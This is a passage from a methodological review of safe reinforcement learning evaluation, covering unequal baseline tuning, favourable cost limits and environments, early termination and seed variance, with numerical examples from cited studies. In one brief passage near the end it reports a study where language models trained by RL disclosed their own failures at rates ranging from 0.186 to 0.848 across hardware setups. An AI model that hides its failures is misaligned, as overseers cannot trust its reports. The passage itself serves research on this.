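Averaged over the tasks, rankings of the four algorithms were wrong 27% of the time with three runs and 14% with ten. Any mistake in the order counted as wrong, including a swap of two nearly tied algorithms. A paper that only claims to beat one baseline would be wrong less often. But safe RL papers must also estimate cost, and a small error in that estimate can move a method across the limit.

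The benchmark that Patterson and colleagues propose as a remedy allows each algorithm only one setting for all environments. It has four steps.

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score into the share of all scores in that environment that it beats, so that environments with different scales can be averaged.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average.
4. Rerun that setting many more times and report the new result.

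With three runs per setting to choose the settings and 250 runs for the final test, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. Rankings on individual tasks were less certain. The whole procedure took about 1,760 hours of processor time, compared with 2,200 hours for separate tuning with ten runs.

Limiting each algorithm to one setting also lowered its scores, sometimes by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One neural-network algorithm that had looked reliable with separate tuning did worse than random actions on two tasks. The simpler algorithms lost the most, which Patterson and colleagues attribute to their having 72 settings to choose from, compared with 48 for the others. This is a measured example of the best-of-k effect, although the two kinds of algorithm also differ in other ways.

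### One setting that changed the order in CRAX

CRAX provides the clearest measurement of the effect of tuning in safe RL. Tomilin and colleagues took their default settings from Brax, a simulation library whose defaults suit walking robots without safety constraints. They varied one hyperparameter at a time on three tasks at the lowest difficulty level, with three seeds per setting and d = 25. The next table shows the results for the Lagrangian version of PPO on Point Push, CRAX's version of the Push task, with defaults in bold.

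| Hyperparameter | Values tried | Return on Point Push |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001, **0.0005**, 0.001 | 10.1, **25.3**, 51.4 |
| Entropy coefficient (bonus for varied actions) | 0, **0.005**, 0.02 | 4.7, **25.3**, 70.1 |
| Discount factor for future reward | 0.95, **0.99**, 0.995 | 33.8, **25.3**, 14.7 |
| GAE λ (how far estimates of an action's value look ahead) | 0.9, **0.95**, 0.99 | 19.9, **25.3**, 21.3 |
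| Clip value | 0.1, 0.2, **0.3** | 81.2, 74.7, **25.3** |
| Learning rate of the multiplier | **3**, 10, 30 | **32.1**, 39.4, 23.7 |

The first five rows come from runs of 300 million steps and the last from runs of 500 million, which is why the default return differs.

The clip value had the largest effect. PPO keeps its policy updates small with a clip, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (30% at a clip value of 0.3, 10% at 0.1). PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and P3O (a method whose cost penalty grows while the policy violates the limit) all use the clip, but FOCOPS does not. The arrows below show the change in return when the clip value drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

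| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |

At the default settings, FOCOPS leads on all three tasks. With the lower clip value, the other methods overtake it on Point Push, match it on Point Goal, and close most of the gap on Reacher Reach. CRAX's overall ranking, in which FOCOPS does well, uses the default clip value of 0.3.

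The gain of 56 on Point Push is too large to be luck, even with only three seeds. PPO-Lagrangian's return at the default was 25.3, 32.1 and 26.6 in three separate sets of runs, so chance and training length account for differences of about 7. The default settings must have limited unconstrained PPO as well, because its return of 64.5 in the main comparison was lower than PPO-Lagrangian reached within the cost limit at the lower clip value, and a constraint cannot raise the best achievable return.

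Tuning also improves FOCOPS, which has a coefficient that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 raised the return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, still 10 below the best PPO-Lagrangian result. However, FOCOPS's return at its default was 52.8 in the sweep and 64.3 in the main comparison, so a gap of 10 could be due to chance. The sweep therefore removes FOCOPS's lead on this task but doesn't establish which method is better once both are tuned. It also changed only one setting at a time, and the best clip value was the lowest one tried, so a lower value might do better.

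The costs would not have revealed the poor tuning, because on Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit by more than 1.5 in only one of the settings tried. A badly tuned baseline can therefore satisfy the constraint and look properly trained while earning a third of the return it could. Tuning only the part of the method that handles safety would not have helped either. A tenfold change in the multiplier's learning rate moved PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push between 23.7 and 39.4, far below what changing the clip value achieved.

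Identical settings can still put some methods at a large disadvantage, as happened when Tomilin and colleagues gave all the PPO-based methods the same defaults.

### A learning rate that ruins a baseline

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, October 2026) reports a more extreme case. It proposes RADPO, which predicts how likely and how soon the agent is to incur a cost and lowers the reward accordingly. One baseline is SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Its policy network, the *actor*, has its own learning rate.

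Simsir and colleagues used two actor learning rates across their ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and neither would have been a fair choice for all ten. They used 0.0003 for eight tasks and 0.000005, a value from existing safe RL software, for the two Goal tasks. To check whether such a low rate was necessary, they raised it to 0.0003 on PointGoal1, the Point robot's Goal task, and the return fell to about zero. For another baseline, CAL, they raised the rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 on the two Circle tasks because CAL's inventors had tuned it on navigation tasks with fixed layouts.

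A team could reasonably have kept 0.0003 throughout, since it works on most of the tasks. But its results would have shown SAC-Lagrangian failing on PointGoal1, and readers might have concluded that the method cannot solve the task. Trying two values would have prevented this.

Simsir and colleagues also describe a bug with the same symptom. SAC-Lagrangian uses a second network, the cost critic, to predict future cost, which in their setup must lie between 0 and 100. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost and nothing stopped the predictions from becoming negative, they fell to about −800 and the return collapsed. Changing the code to prevent negative predictions solved the problem. In a results table, this bug and the wrong learning rate would both appear as a baseline with almost no return.

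### What authors disclose about tuning

Ray and colleagues warned about their hand-set baselines, but later teams used the same software and its defaults for their own comparisons. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) did so to test a method that shows the agent how much of its cost limit remains and penalises it once the limit is used up.

Sootla and colleagues report unequal tuning in both directions in their appendix. On Safety Gym, they tuned Sauté and left the Lagrangian method and CPO at their defaults. The values they list for Sauté allow 108 combinations, though they do not state how many they tried. On two simpler tasks, a double pendulum and a robot arm, they tuned the Lagrangian method instead, with 81 possible combinations, and left Sauté at its defaults. The pendulum search found nothing clearly better than the default. The learning rate they chose for the penalty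 on Safety Gym, 0.03, is not among the values they list, so the published ranges do not cover the full search.

They also compared Sauté with PID-Lagrangian, which did not differ significantly from the plain Lagrangian method "even after significant tuning efforts". They give the final settings but not the number or range of settings tried. More tuning might not have produced a difference between the two methods on the Point robot's task, because the average cost without any constraint was 16.2, already below the limit of 20, which left the multiplier little to correct. The limit did matter on the robot arm, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged there.

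Sootla and colleagues, who introduced Sauté, set its discount factor for future costs to 1 in all their experiments, which means no discounting. When Tomilin and colleagues later used Sauté as a baseline, they set the factor to 0.99 by default and also tried 0.95 and 0.999, but not 1. At 0.99, the remaining allowance grows by about 1% at every step, so the agent can incur much more total cost before the penalty applies. On Point Goal, its cost was 93.6 against a limit of 25. At 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2, but the return fell below zero, so a value of 1 might not have made the method work well on this task.

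Simsir and colleagues are unusually open about their tuning. They adjusted five of RADPO's settings for each task, and one of them ranges from 0.025 to 2.4 across the ten tasks. They ran PPO-Lagrangian at its published settings, without tuning it for individual tasks, and partly tuned some other baselines. The appendix lists the chosen values but not how many the team tried, so readers cannot compare exactly how much tuning each method received. RADPO had a higher return and a lower cost than every baseline on both Circle tasks, but some baselines did better on the Ant and Hopper robots despite RADPO's extra tuning.

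Some teams reuse another paper's baselines and code. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) used four baselines as implemented for the Recovery RL paper and followed that paper's tuning procedure. Their own method, which plans ahead with a learned model, needed little tuning. They tried planning 5 and 10 steps ahead and kept 10. Reusing baselines saves work and prevents a team from deliberately weakening its competitors. But the Recovery RL paper had used three of the four baselines as competitors to its own method, so any weakness in their setup carries over to the new comparison.

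A count of hyperparameters also leaves out decisions made during development. In theory, the method of Thomas and colleagues uses the most pessimistic of several predictions, but in practice they used the average because it worked better. This choice was a form of tuning, like choosing a learning rate, but it would not appear in a tuning budget. Researchers make many such choices for their own method and usually none for a baseline.

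These papers document unequal tuning, but they are too few to show how common it is in safe RL or whether it usually favours the new method or the baselines. There is better evidence for how much undertuning the baselines could affect results than for how often it happens.

### When unequal tuning can be defended

Equal tuning budgets are not always fair, because some methods have more settings than others. Trying three values for each of RADPO's five task-specific settings takes 243 combinations, while a method with one such setting needs three. A budget of 20 combinations would cover all of the second search but only 8% of the first, so it would understate what RADPO can do. But anyone who wants to use RADPO has to carry out the larger search, so the comparison should take the size of that search into account. The results of Patterson and colleagues also suggest that a method with more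 settings has more chances to fit one particular task.

Using the same hyperparameter values for every method can also make a comparison unfair. When Simsir and colleagues replaced RADPO's safety signal with alternatives, they adjusted the penalty's weight for each one to keep the average penalty the same. With a fixed weight, an alternative might have performed worse only because its penalty was too strong.

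Computing time is the most common practical obstacle to tuning baselines as much as the new method. On PointGoal1, Simsir and colleagues measured 4.1 milliseconds per step for RADPO and 139.8 for the baseline ALGD, which by default performs 40 times as many updates. A run of three million steps therefore takes about three and a half hours for RADPO and almost five days for ALGD. Testing twenty settings with three seeds each on the same computer would take nine days for RADPO and 291 for ALGD. A team with limited hardware will tune the faster method more.

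Faster simulators weaken this excuse. Tomilin and colleagues completed a 500-million-step PPO run on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes, so the same 60 runs would take 13 hours. Even a small search helps when computing is limited. In the calculation above, trying five settings brings 62% of the gain from trying 20. Limited computing explains why a team did not tune a baseline, but it does not make the resulting comparison more accurate.

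The best defence of tuning baselines less is that a method which works without tuning has a real advantage, especially on physical robots, where every setting tried can cause damage. Thomas and colleagues calculate the size of their penalty from the observed rewards and the number of steps planned ahead, so the user does not have to search for it. A paper can reasonably claim that its method works best with default settings if all methods run at their defaults on tasks that were not used to choose those defaults. This is a different claim from saying that the method is better when all methods are tuned.

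Some evidence supports the first claim for FOCOPS. The method led on all three of CRAX's tuning tasks at the default settings, and its return changed less than the other methods' returns when the shared settings changed. But on Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk without using some of its feet, FOCOPS earned 0.4 at the defaults while PPO-Lagrangian earned 15.5.

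## Environments and cost limits that favour the proposed method

A comparison can favour one method even when all are tuned equally. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, how much of it to allow, how crowded the environment is and when an episode ends, and each decision can change which method ranks first.

A test is *favourable* to a method if a design choice in the test raises the method's ranking and that choice is not part of the paper's claim. Suppose a method beats its baselines at a cost limit of 0 and loses to them at 25. The test at 0 is fair if the paper claims that the method is better where no violation is acceptable, but favourable if the paper claims better safe RL in general. The definition covers both public and self-constructed environments, but it requires evidence that another reasonable choice would have changed the ranking.

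### What the constraint counts

Most baselines limit only the expected total cost of an episode, while some methods try to prevent every unsafe step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) compares SUCBVI, an algorithm designed to prevent unsafe steps, with three CMDP algorithms. SUCBVI converged to the highest reward possible under its safety constraint, and the CMDP algorithms converged to policies with a low expected violation, as they were designed to do. SUCBVI does better when unsafe steps are counted. Ranking by return under an expected limit would tend to favour the CMDP algorithms, because every policy without violations also satisfies that limit, so the best return under it is at least as high as the best return without violations.

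*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its methods on a benchmark that does not favour them. The methods constrain the cost of each step, but Safety-Gymnasium limits the expected total. The paper therefore converts the limit d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A limit of 25 becomes 0.25 per step at γ = 0.99 and 0.025 at γ = 0.999. Only the second figure matches 25 unsafe steps spread over an episode of 1,000. The mismatch was clearest on the Car robot's Button task, where a version with a fixed penalty weight either exceeded the limit or lost its reward. The paper reports this as a boundary of the method's scope, which is more useful to readers than leaving the task out.

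The shape of the cost signal matters too. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues assign a fixed cost to every step above a speed limit, but a cost that grows with height when a robot rises above a threshold. A growing cost shows the learner which way to improve while it is still in violation. Without that information, a method trained under a fixed cost has to rely more on its own estimate of future harm.

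### How a strict limit changes the baselines

With a cost limit of zero, a Lagrangian method can't relax its penalty to recover lost return, which is half of what it was designed to do. Costs are never negative, so when d = 0 the plain update rule's change to the multiplier, η(J_c − d), is never negative either. The penalty therefore rises after every unsafe episode and never falls, however safe the later behaviour is.

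*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 for all its baselines, including CPO, FOCOPS and several Lagrangian methods, because it aims for policies that almost surely never incur a cost. This limit is part of the paper's claim, since its full title names hard constraints. The results therefore apply to the hard-constraint problem, but they cannot show how the same methods compare at the limits of 20 or 25 that other researchers usually set for them.

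A strict cost limit can also reduce a baseline's training data. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn from recorded episodes instead of new trials, and reports its main results at a limit of 5 for every method. One baseline, BC-Safe, imitates only the recorded episodes that satisfy the limit, so a lower limit leaves it fewer examples. The paper also examines how its own method's return and cost change as the limit rises. The baselines would need to be tested over the same range of limits to show whether the strict limit favours the method.

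### Spoor and colleagues' return-cost frontiers

Spoor and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) measured how much the cost limit matters for the two common ways of updating a Lagrange multiplier, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). In the other four, a simulated walking or hopping robot must move forwards without breaking a speed limit.

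They first trained policies with fixed multipliers. For each task, they chose 25 values between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and trained ten seeds at each value for 35 million steps. They then averaged the return and cost over the last 5% of training. Plotting the 25 points gives an estimate of the *return-cost frontier*, the highest return available at each level of cost. Next, they trained agents at two cost limits per task with three kinds of multiplier: the best fixed value for that limit, the plain rule, and the PID rule. The 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs took about 57,000 processor-core hours.

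The slope of the frontier is the extra return an agent can earn when the cost limit rises by one unit, so tightening the limit loses more return where the frontier is steeper. On Circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and flatter above that. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. A limit of 25 therefore restricts the agent to very different degrees on different tasks.

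The slope determines how much return a method loses by being too cautious. At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier ended well below the limit on both Circle and Button. On Circle its cost was 4.75 and its return was 45.2, 2% less than the PID rule earned at a cost of 23.4. On Button its cost was 14.1 and its return was 3.79, 30% less than the PID rule's. An overcautious method would therefore compare better with the PID rule on Circle than on Button.

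The next table shows which of the two update rules had the higher return, counting only rules that stayed within the cost limit. The limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the speed-limited tasks.

| Task | Stricter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | plain | PID |
| Point Goal | plain | neither feasible |
| Point Button | plain | PID |
| Point Push | plain | PID |
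| Hopper | plain | PID |
| Walker2d | plain | plain |
| HalfCheetah | PID | PID |
| Ant | PID | plain |

Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the plain rule came first eight times and the PID rule seven times. On five of the eight tasks, the better rule depended on the limit. The pattern was most regular on the four navigation tasks. The plain rule won all four at a limit of 10, while the PID rule won three at a limit of 25 and neither rule was feasible on the fourth. The fixed multiplier, which relies on knowing a good penalty weight in advance, beat both rules in only two of the 16 combinations.

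### PointButton1 at two limits

The Point robot's Button task at difficulty level 1, PointButton1, shows how two opposing papers could both report true results.

| Multiplier | Return at limit 10 | Cost at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Cost at limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.28 | 11.39 | 3.79 | 14.11 |
| Plain rule | 0.47 | 7.78 | 5.59 | 26.73 |
| PID rule | 3.83 | 15.56 | 5.41 | 24.85 |

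At a limit of 10, the plain rule is the only feasible method. At 25, it is infeasible and the PID rule is the best feasible method. A team that had invented either rule could therefore report only the limit that favours its method and write that it satisfies the constraint where the other rule fails, without building a new environment or leaving the baseline untuned. The first pair of columns would support this claim for the plain rule, and the last pair would support it for the PID rule.

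Neither win would mean much. The plain rule's robot had a return of 0.47, so it was safe mainly because it achieved almost nothing. An unconstrained agent earned 26.1 on this task in the experiments of Ji and colleagues. At the looser limit, the PID rule passed by 0.15, much less than the spread between its seeds. With a 10% tolerance, the plain rule would have passed as well, with the higher return.

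Spoor and colleagues tested the PID rule with only one set of constants. Its integral constant was 0.0001, while the plain rule's learning rate was 0.035, so a PID rule with larger constants might also have stayed within the limit of 10. They used PPO as the underlying algorithm, and preliminary runs with SAC produced frontiers of a different shape. The study therefore does not establish which rule suits strict limits, but it does show that the limit alone can determine which rule performs better when the settings are held constant.

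Using one cost limit for every task would stop authors from choosing limits task by task, but it would not be neutral. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets limits according to each task's difficulty, and repeats its experiments with a limit of 20 for every task as a check. On Push and Button, returns fell to between −2.7 and 2.6 for all four methods, and the paper concludes that the methods had become indistinguishable. This is true of their returns, but their costs on Button still ranged from 3.4 to 25.7. On Push, the paper's own method would have narrowly exceeded the uniform limit, with a cost of 20.66. Limits that vary by task can make a test more informative, but they also give authors another choice to make for each task.

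*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) instead gives each method a different safety threshold so that all of them end training at a similar level of safety, then compares their performance. This removes the advantage of a method that happens to land just under the limit. But the authors have to search for each method's threshold, and they still choose the safety level at which the methods are compared.

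### Hazard density

The number of hazards in an environment affects the gaps between safe methods. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues measured returns relative to unconstrained PPO. Averaged over the nine level 1 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.509 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.354, a lead of 44%. In the denser level 2 environments, the returns were 0.153 and 0.126, a lead of 21%. Researchers who wanted to present TRPO-Lagrangian as a clear improvement would do better to test it in the sparser level 1 environments.

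The position of the hazards matters as well as their number. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports how often an agent reaches its goal safely while the costs in a grid change. If the forbidden squares block every path, no method can achieve a rate above zero. The paper warns readers not to compare rates across layouts directly. Rates from a single custom layout are also hard to interpret, because a safe success rate of 60% could be near the maximum or far below it, and readers cannot tell unless the authors report that maximum.

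### Ending the episode on violation

Suppose an environment ends each episode at the first unsafe step, and an unsafe step has a cost of 1. No episode can then have a total cost above 1, so every policy satisfies a cost limit of d = 25, including one that drives straight into a hazard. Ending episodes this way keeps the reported cost low without making the robot any better at avoiding harm.

In a milder case, the early-terminated methods in the software library *OmniSafe* (2023) stop an episode once the cost passes the permitted range. According to a note to the results, this is why some of their costs are exactly 25.00. A results table would list these methods as meeting the limit, although the stopping rule enforces it. The rule would not be available to a delivery robot in a crowded corridor, which cannot end the episode when its collisions reach a limit.

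Ending episodes also changes what the agent learns. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, treats termination as a loss of all future reward, though the simulation can continue. It makes termination more likely as the violation grows. The paper argues that terminating at any violation is too conservative and gives the agent no useful signal for recovery, since the episode always ends once the agent enters the unsafe region. A strict stopping rule would therefore favour methods that learn to avoid the unsafe region over methods that learn to recover from it. SafeRL-Kit removed such a rule from Recovery RL for a related reason.

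### Robots, actions and sensors

Some methods correct an action just before the robot carries it out, usually by choosing the closest action they predict to be safe. Which action is closest depends on how the environment represents actions. For example, a robot's action might consist of one number for turning and one for speed, both between −1 and 1. If the designer doubles the top speed that the value 1 stands for, slowing down by a given amount takes half as large a change in the speed number. The method will then tend to brake where it would previously have steered. Ray and colleagues warn that such methods can be sensitive to how actions are represented, and say it is unclear whether Safety Gym's own choices are optimal.

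An algorithm's lead can also disappear when the robot changes. In their experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian's relative return on the Point robot was 62% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, at 0.565 against 0.348. On the Car, which must coordinate its two wheels both to turn and to drive, the two algorithms were nearly equal, at 0.374 and 0.373.

Safety Gym also lets users choose what the agent observes. Predicting future cost is easier with the standard range sensors, which give separate readings for hazards and goals, than with camera images. With images, the method must first learn to recognise a hazard.

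The camera-based suite *HASARD* (2025) found the PID version of PPO the most effective of its baselines, because it met the cost limits consistently and outperformed the others most often. The plain Lagrangian version often had the lowest reward. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, however, the PID rule exceeded the limit in seven of 16 combinations. The agents' inputs, the tasks and the PID constants may all have contributed to this difference, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

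### Prior knowledge and a safe start

An agent that knows nothing about its task must take unsafe actions to learn which actions are unsafe. Ray and colleagues note that ordinary methods without a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events throughout training. A method that starts with the robot's equations of motion, or with a policy already known to be safe, can avoid much of this unsafe experience. A violation count that starts at the first step therefore reflects the knowledge supplied in advance as well as the learning algorithm.

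*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) adds a correction controller that overrides the learner's actions, and reports no violations during training. Its safe RL baseline is CPO with a limit of 0.01 on total discounted cost. CPO violated the constraint while learning but found a safe policy after about 100 to 150 episodes. An unconstrained learner needed around 400 episodes, and the new method learned at a similar rate. CPO's final policy took about 80 steps to complete the task, compared with 47 to 50 for the unconstrained learner.

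The experiment supports the claim that a correction controller can prevent violations during learning, but it does not show that the underlying learning algorithm is better than CPO, because CPO had no controller to override its mistakes. Giving both algorithms the same controller would separate the two effects.

### The choice between public suites

Researchers can avoid all these decisions by using a public suite as it stands, but they still have to choose which one. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tests how much this choice matters using Hopper, a one-legged robot that exists in two standard suites. The tests involve no safety constraint, so they concern reinforcement learning in general.

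In the OpenAI Gym version, the robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forwards, and the episode ends if it falls. The DeepMind Control Suite version gives the robot an extra joint, keeps the reward per step between 0 and 1, and runs the episode for 1,000 steps even if the robot is lying on the floor. Voelcker and colleagues made a third version by removing the early ending from the Gym environment. They ran 30 seeds of SAC and of two methods that also learn a model of their surroundings, MBPO and ALM.

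The model-based methods MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better on the Gym version, but earned no reward on the DeepMind version, where SAC earned some. A paper on either method would look like progress in one suite and a failure in the other. Early episode endings in Gym do not explain most of this gap, because removing them hurt MBPO but left SAC and ALM with similar returns. TD-MPC2, a newer method that also learns a model, does well on the DeepMind version, so the failure is not common to all such methods.

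The ending does matter for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which receives no reward from the task and learns a set of behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In the original paper, it learned various ways of moving on the Gym Hopper. On the DeepMind version, Voelcker and colleagues found that the robot settled into different motionless poses, which are easy to tell apart. The skills in the original paper therefore depended on a feature of the environment that readers could easily have considered incidental.

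They anticipate the objection that different results are unsurprising because the two robots have different joints and sensors. They answer that an algorithm presented as general should cope with two versions of the same task. This answer is persuasive when a paper claims generality, but it would not apply to a paper that claimed only to control the Gym Hopper.

Safe RL has a similar divide within a single suite. Ji and colleagues compared eight safe methods on Safety-Gymnasium at a cost limit of 25. Four were *second-order* methods (CPO, PCPO, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian), which compute each update from an estimate of how strongly each parameter affects the policy. The other four, including PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, were *first-order* methods, which take many small gradient steps. They report that the second-order methods earned less reward than the first-order methods in the speed-limited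 tasks, but violated constraints less for a similar reward in the navigation tasks.

The counts below show how often each method was the best feasible one across the tasks in their results. The navigation tasks are the 20 at difficulty level 1, which test each of five robots on four tasks.

| Tasks | Second-order method first | First-order method first | None feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and Push (10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
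| Button and Circle (10) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Speed-limited (6) | 1 | 5 | 0 |

By this measure, the second-order advantage in navigation comes almost entirely from Goal and Push. Some leads are tiny, and on Hopper the best first-order method beat CPO by only 0.2%. Still, a team could make either family of methods look better by testing on only half of the navigation tasks, and each half would look like a reasonable selection.

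### When a favourable test misleads

A test designed around a method can be the best way to show how the method works. *Assured RL* (2020) places an agent in a small maze where bumping into a wall counts as a violation. The agent permanently discards any action it learns is unsafe. An ordinary Q-learning agent can repeat such an action even after assigning it a value of minus infinity, because it sometimes explores at random. Both agents learned the route at a similar speed, but the Q-learning agent kept hitting walls while the other agent's violations levelled off.

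The maze suits this method very well because it has a limited number of squares and actions, so an agent that never repeats an unsafe action can make only a limited number of mistakes. A driving robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so avoiding repeats would not limit its violations in the same way. But the maze isolates the mechanism, and other sources of error might have obscured it in a more realistic test. The design would mislead only if the paper used the maze to claim that its agent is safer than other methods in general.

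A broad claim should be tested across the range of conditions it covers. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a multiplier rule that estimates disturbances in the cost and moves the target gradually towards the limit. They claim "superior effectiveness for Safe RL in complex environments" and report up to 74% fewer violations than earlier Lagrangian methods. Their main tests are broad in some respects, covering three robots, four tasks and four underlying algorithms, with five seeds each. However, their table of settings lists only one cost limit, 25, for the new rule, the PID rule and the plain rule.

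This does not mean that the new rule would lose at other limits, but its results on Hopper show why the question matters. With TRPO as the underlying algorithm, the new rule had an average cost of 12.0 and a return of 1,081, while the PID rule had a cost of 24.4 and a return of 1,448. Both average costs are within the limit. The new rule's large safety margin reduced its return by a quarter, on a task where Spoor and colleagues found the frontier steep below a cost of 25. However, only 0.9% of its episodes violated the limit, against 39.3% for the PID rule, so a user who cares about violations in individual episodes might still prefer it.

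Researchers can favour their own method unintentionally, for example by developing it only at their software's default cost limit, or deliberately, by trying several limits and reporting the one that makes it look best. Using the results of Spoor and colleagues, a team free to choose either of the two limits for each task could report a win for the plain rule on seven of the eight tasks, or for the PID rule on six.

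A published table looks the same whether or not the authors were dishonest, so it is not evidence of dishonesty. Dishonesty would matter for judging the authors, but it would not change how far the result generalises.

### Shared suites have favourites too

A common test suite, the obvious alternative to self-constructed benchmarks, also reflects its designers' choices. Safety Gym, SafePO and OmniSafe all use a cost limit of 25 in their main experiments. If most groups develop their methods at that limit, the field will gradually select methods that do well there. The best-of-k effect then operates across research groups, because hundreds of variants are tested on the same tasks and the published ones tend to be those that happened to fit.

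Some shared tasks also provide little evidence that one method is safer than another at the limit used, because nearly all the safe methods meet it. On the six speed-limited tasks of Ji and colleagues, the eight safe methods met the limit in 44 of 48 cases. Such tasks can still distinguish methods by return.

Common suites also favour newer methods over older ones. CPO, for example, predates Safety Gym, whereas researchers could adapt later methods to the suite before publishing them. CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym, and Ray and colleagues inferred that their environments were harder than those in the original tests. However, they had also left out part of the original method, a learned predictor of failures that adjusted the cost signal, which may account for some of the poor results.

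Voelcker and colleagues object that researchers rarely justify their choice of benchmark, even a standard one. A shared suite still lets readers check its baselines against outside scores. A new environment can expose weaknesses that the shared suite doesn't test, especially if its designers also report the tasks on which their own method loses.

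## How random variation and the choice of measure can produce a safety gain

Repeating a comparison can reveal that a gain came from luck, but not that the test favours one method. Most papers report only one comparison, so readers need to know how much the runs of a single method differ to tell a lucky set of runs from a better method.

### Why identical runs diverge

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents that behave very differently, because each agent collects its own training data. A robot that happens to reach the goal early gets to practise reaching goals. One that spends its first episodes inside hazards receives heavy penalties and may learn to stand still, which leaves it with little experience to learn anything else from. *Let's Play Again* (2019) notes that unlucky initial weights or early actions can leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy.

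*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained one agent with 40 seeds per task. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those still had not after 1,000. The other runs were fairly similar. On such a task, an average over three seeds depends heavily on whether it includes a failed run.

Even the same seed can give different results on different hardware, because processors round numbers in slightly different ways. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) measured this effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Across six hardware and software configurations, the rate at which the model disclosed its own failures ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of problems it solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Repeating one configuration gave identical results all five times. The setting is far from robot navigation, but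 the results show that runs with similar task scores can differ greatly in a behaviour that matters for safety.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ between seeds, and their true averages differ by Δ. The number of seeds needed for each method is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the methods are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. Because Δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds.

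The results of Spoor and colleagues provide a case to try this on. On PointGoal1 at a cost limit of 10, they mark the plain update rule as the best feasible method, with a return of 6.62 ± 3.12. The fixed multiplier had 5.80 ± 2.77. If these figures were the true averages and standard deviations, the formula would give

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{3.12^2 + 2.77^2}{0.82^2} \approx 203$$

They ran 10 seeds. If the true gap is 0.82, that gives only about a 10% chance of detecting it and a 27% chance that the worse method comes out ahead. Each run took about 23 processor-core hours, so running 203 seeds for each method would take about 9,300 core-hours, a sixth of what they used for the entire study.

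The gap of 0.82 is a noisy estimate, so 203 seeds is a rough figure. It is better to decide beforehand what difference would matter, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises, and to estimate the spread from a pilot of about ten seeds. If only a gap of 2 mattered here, 35 seeds per method would be enough. Large differences need very few seeds. For example, the PID rule had a cost of 27.47 ± 2.13 on the same task, which is too far above the limit of 10 to be plausibly due to chance.

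Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 10 seeds and a true gap of 0.82, the observed gap must reach about 2.6 to be statistically significant. A team that reported only significant results would therefore report a gain at least three times the true one, even if it ran every experiment honestly.

Random seeds alone produce a significant difference less often than two well-known demonstrations suggest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, did the same with another algorithm and got p = 0.031. They then measured the rate of such false positives by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm at random. With five seeds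 per group, the rate was slightly more than 5% for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and about 10% for a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs.

So the right test prevents most of these false alarms, even with five seeds. But if a paper only compares averages and the two methods are equally good, the new one will have the higher average half the time.

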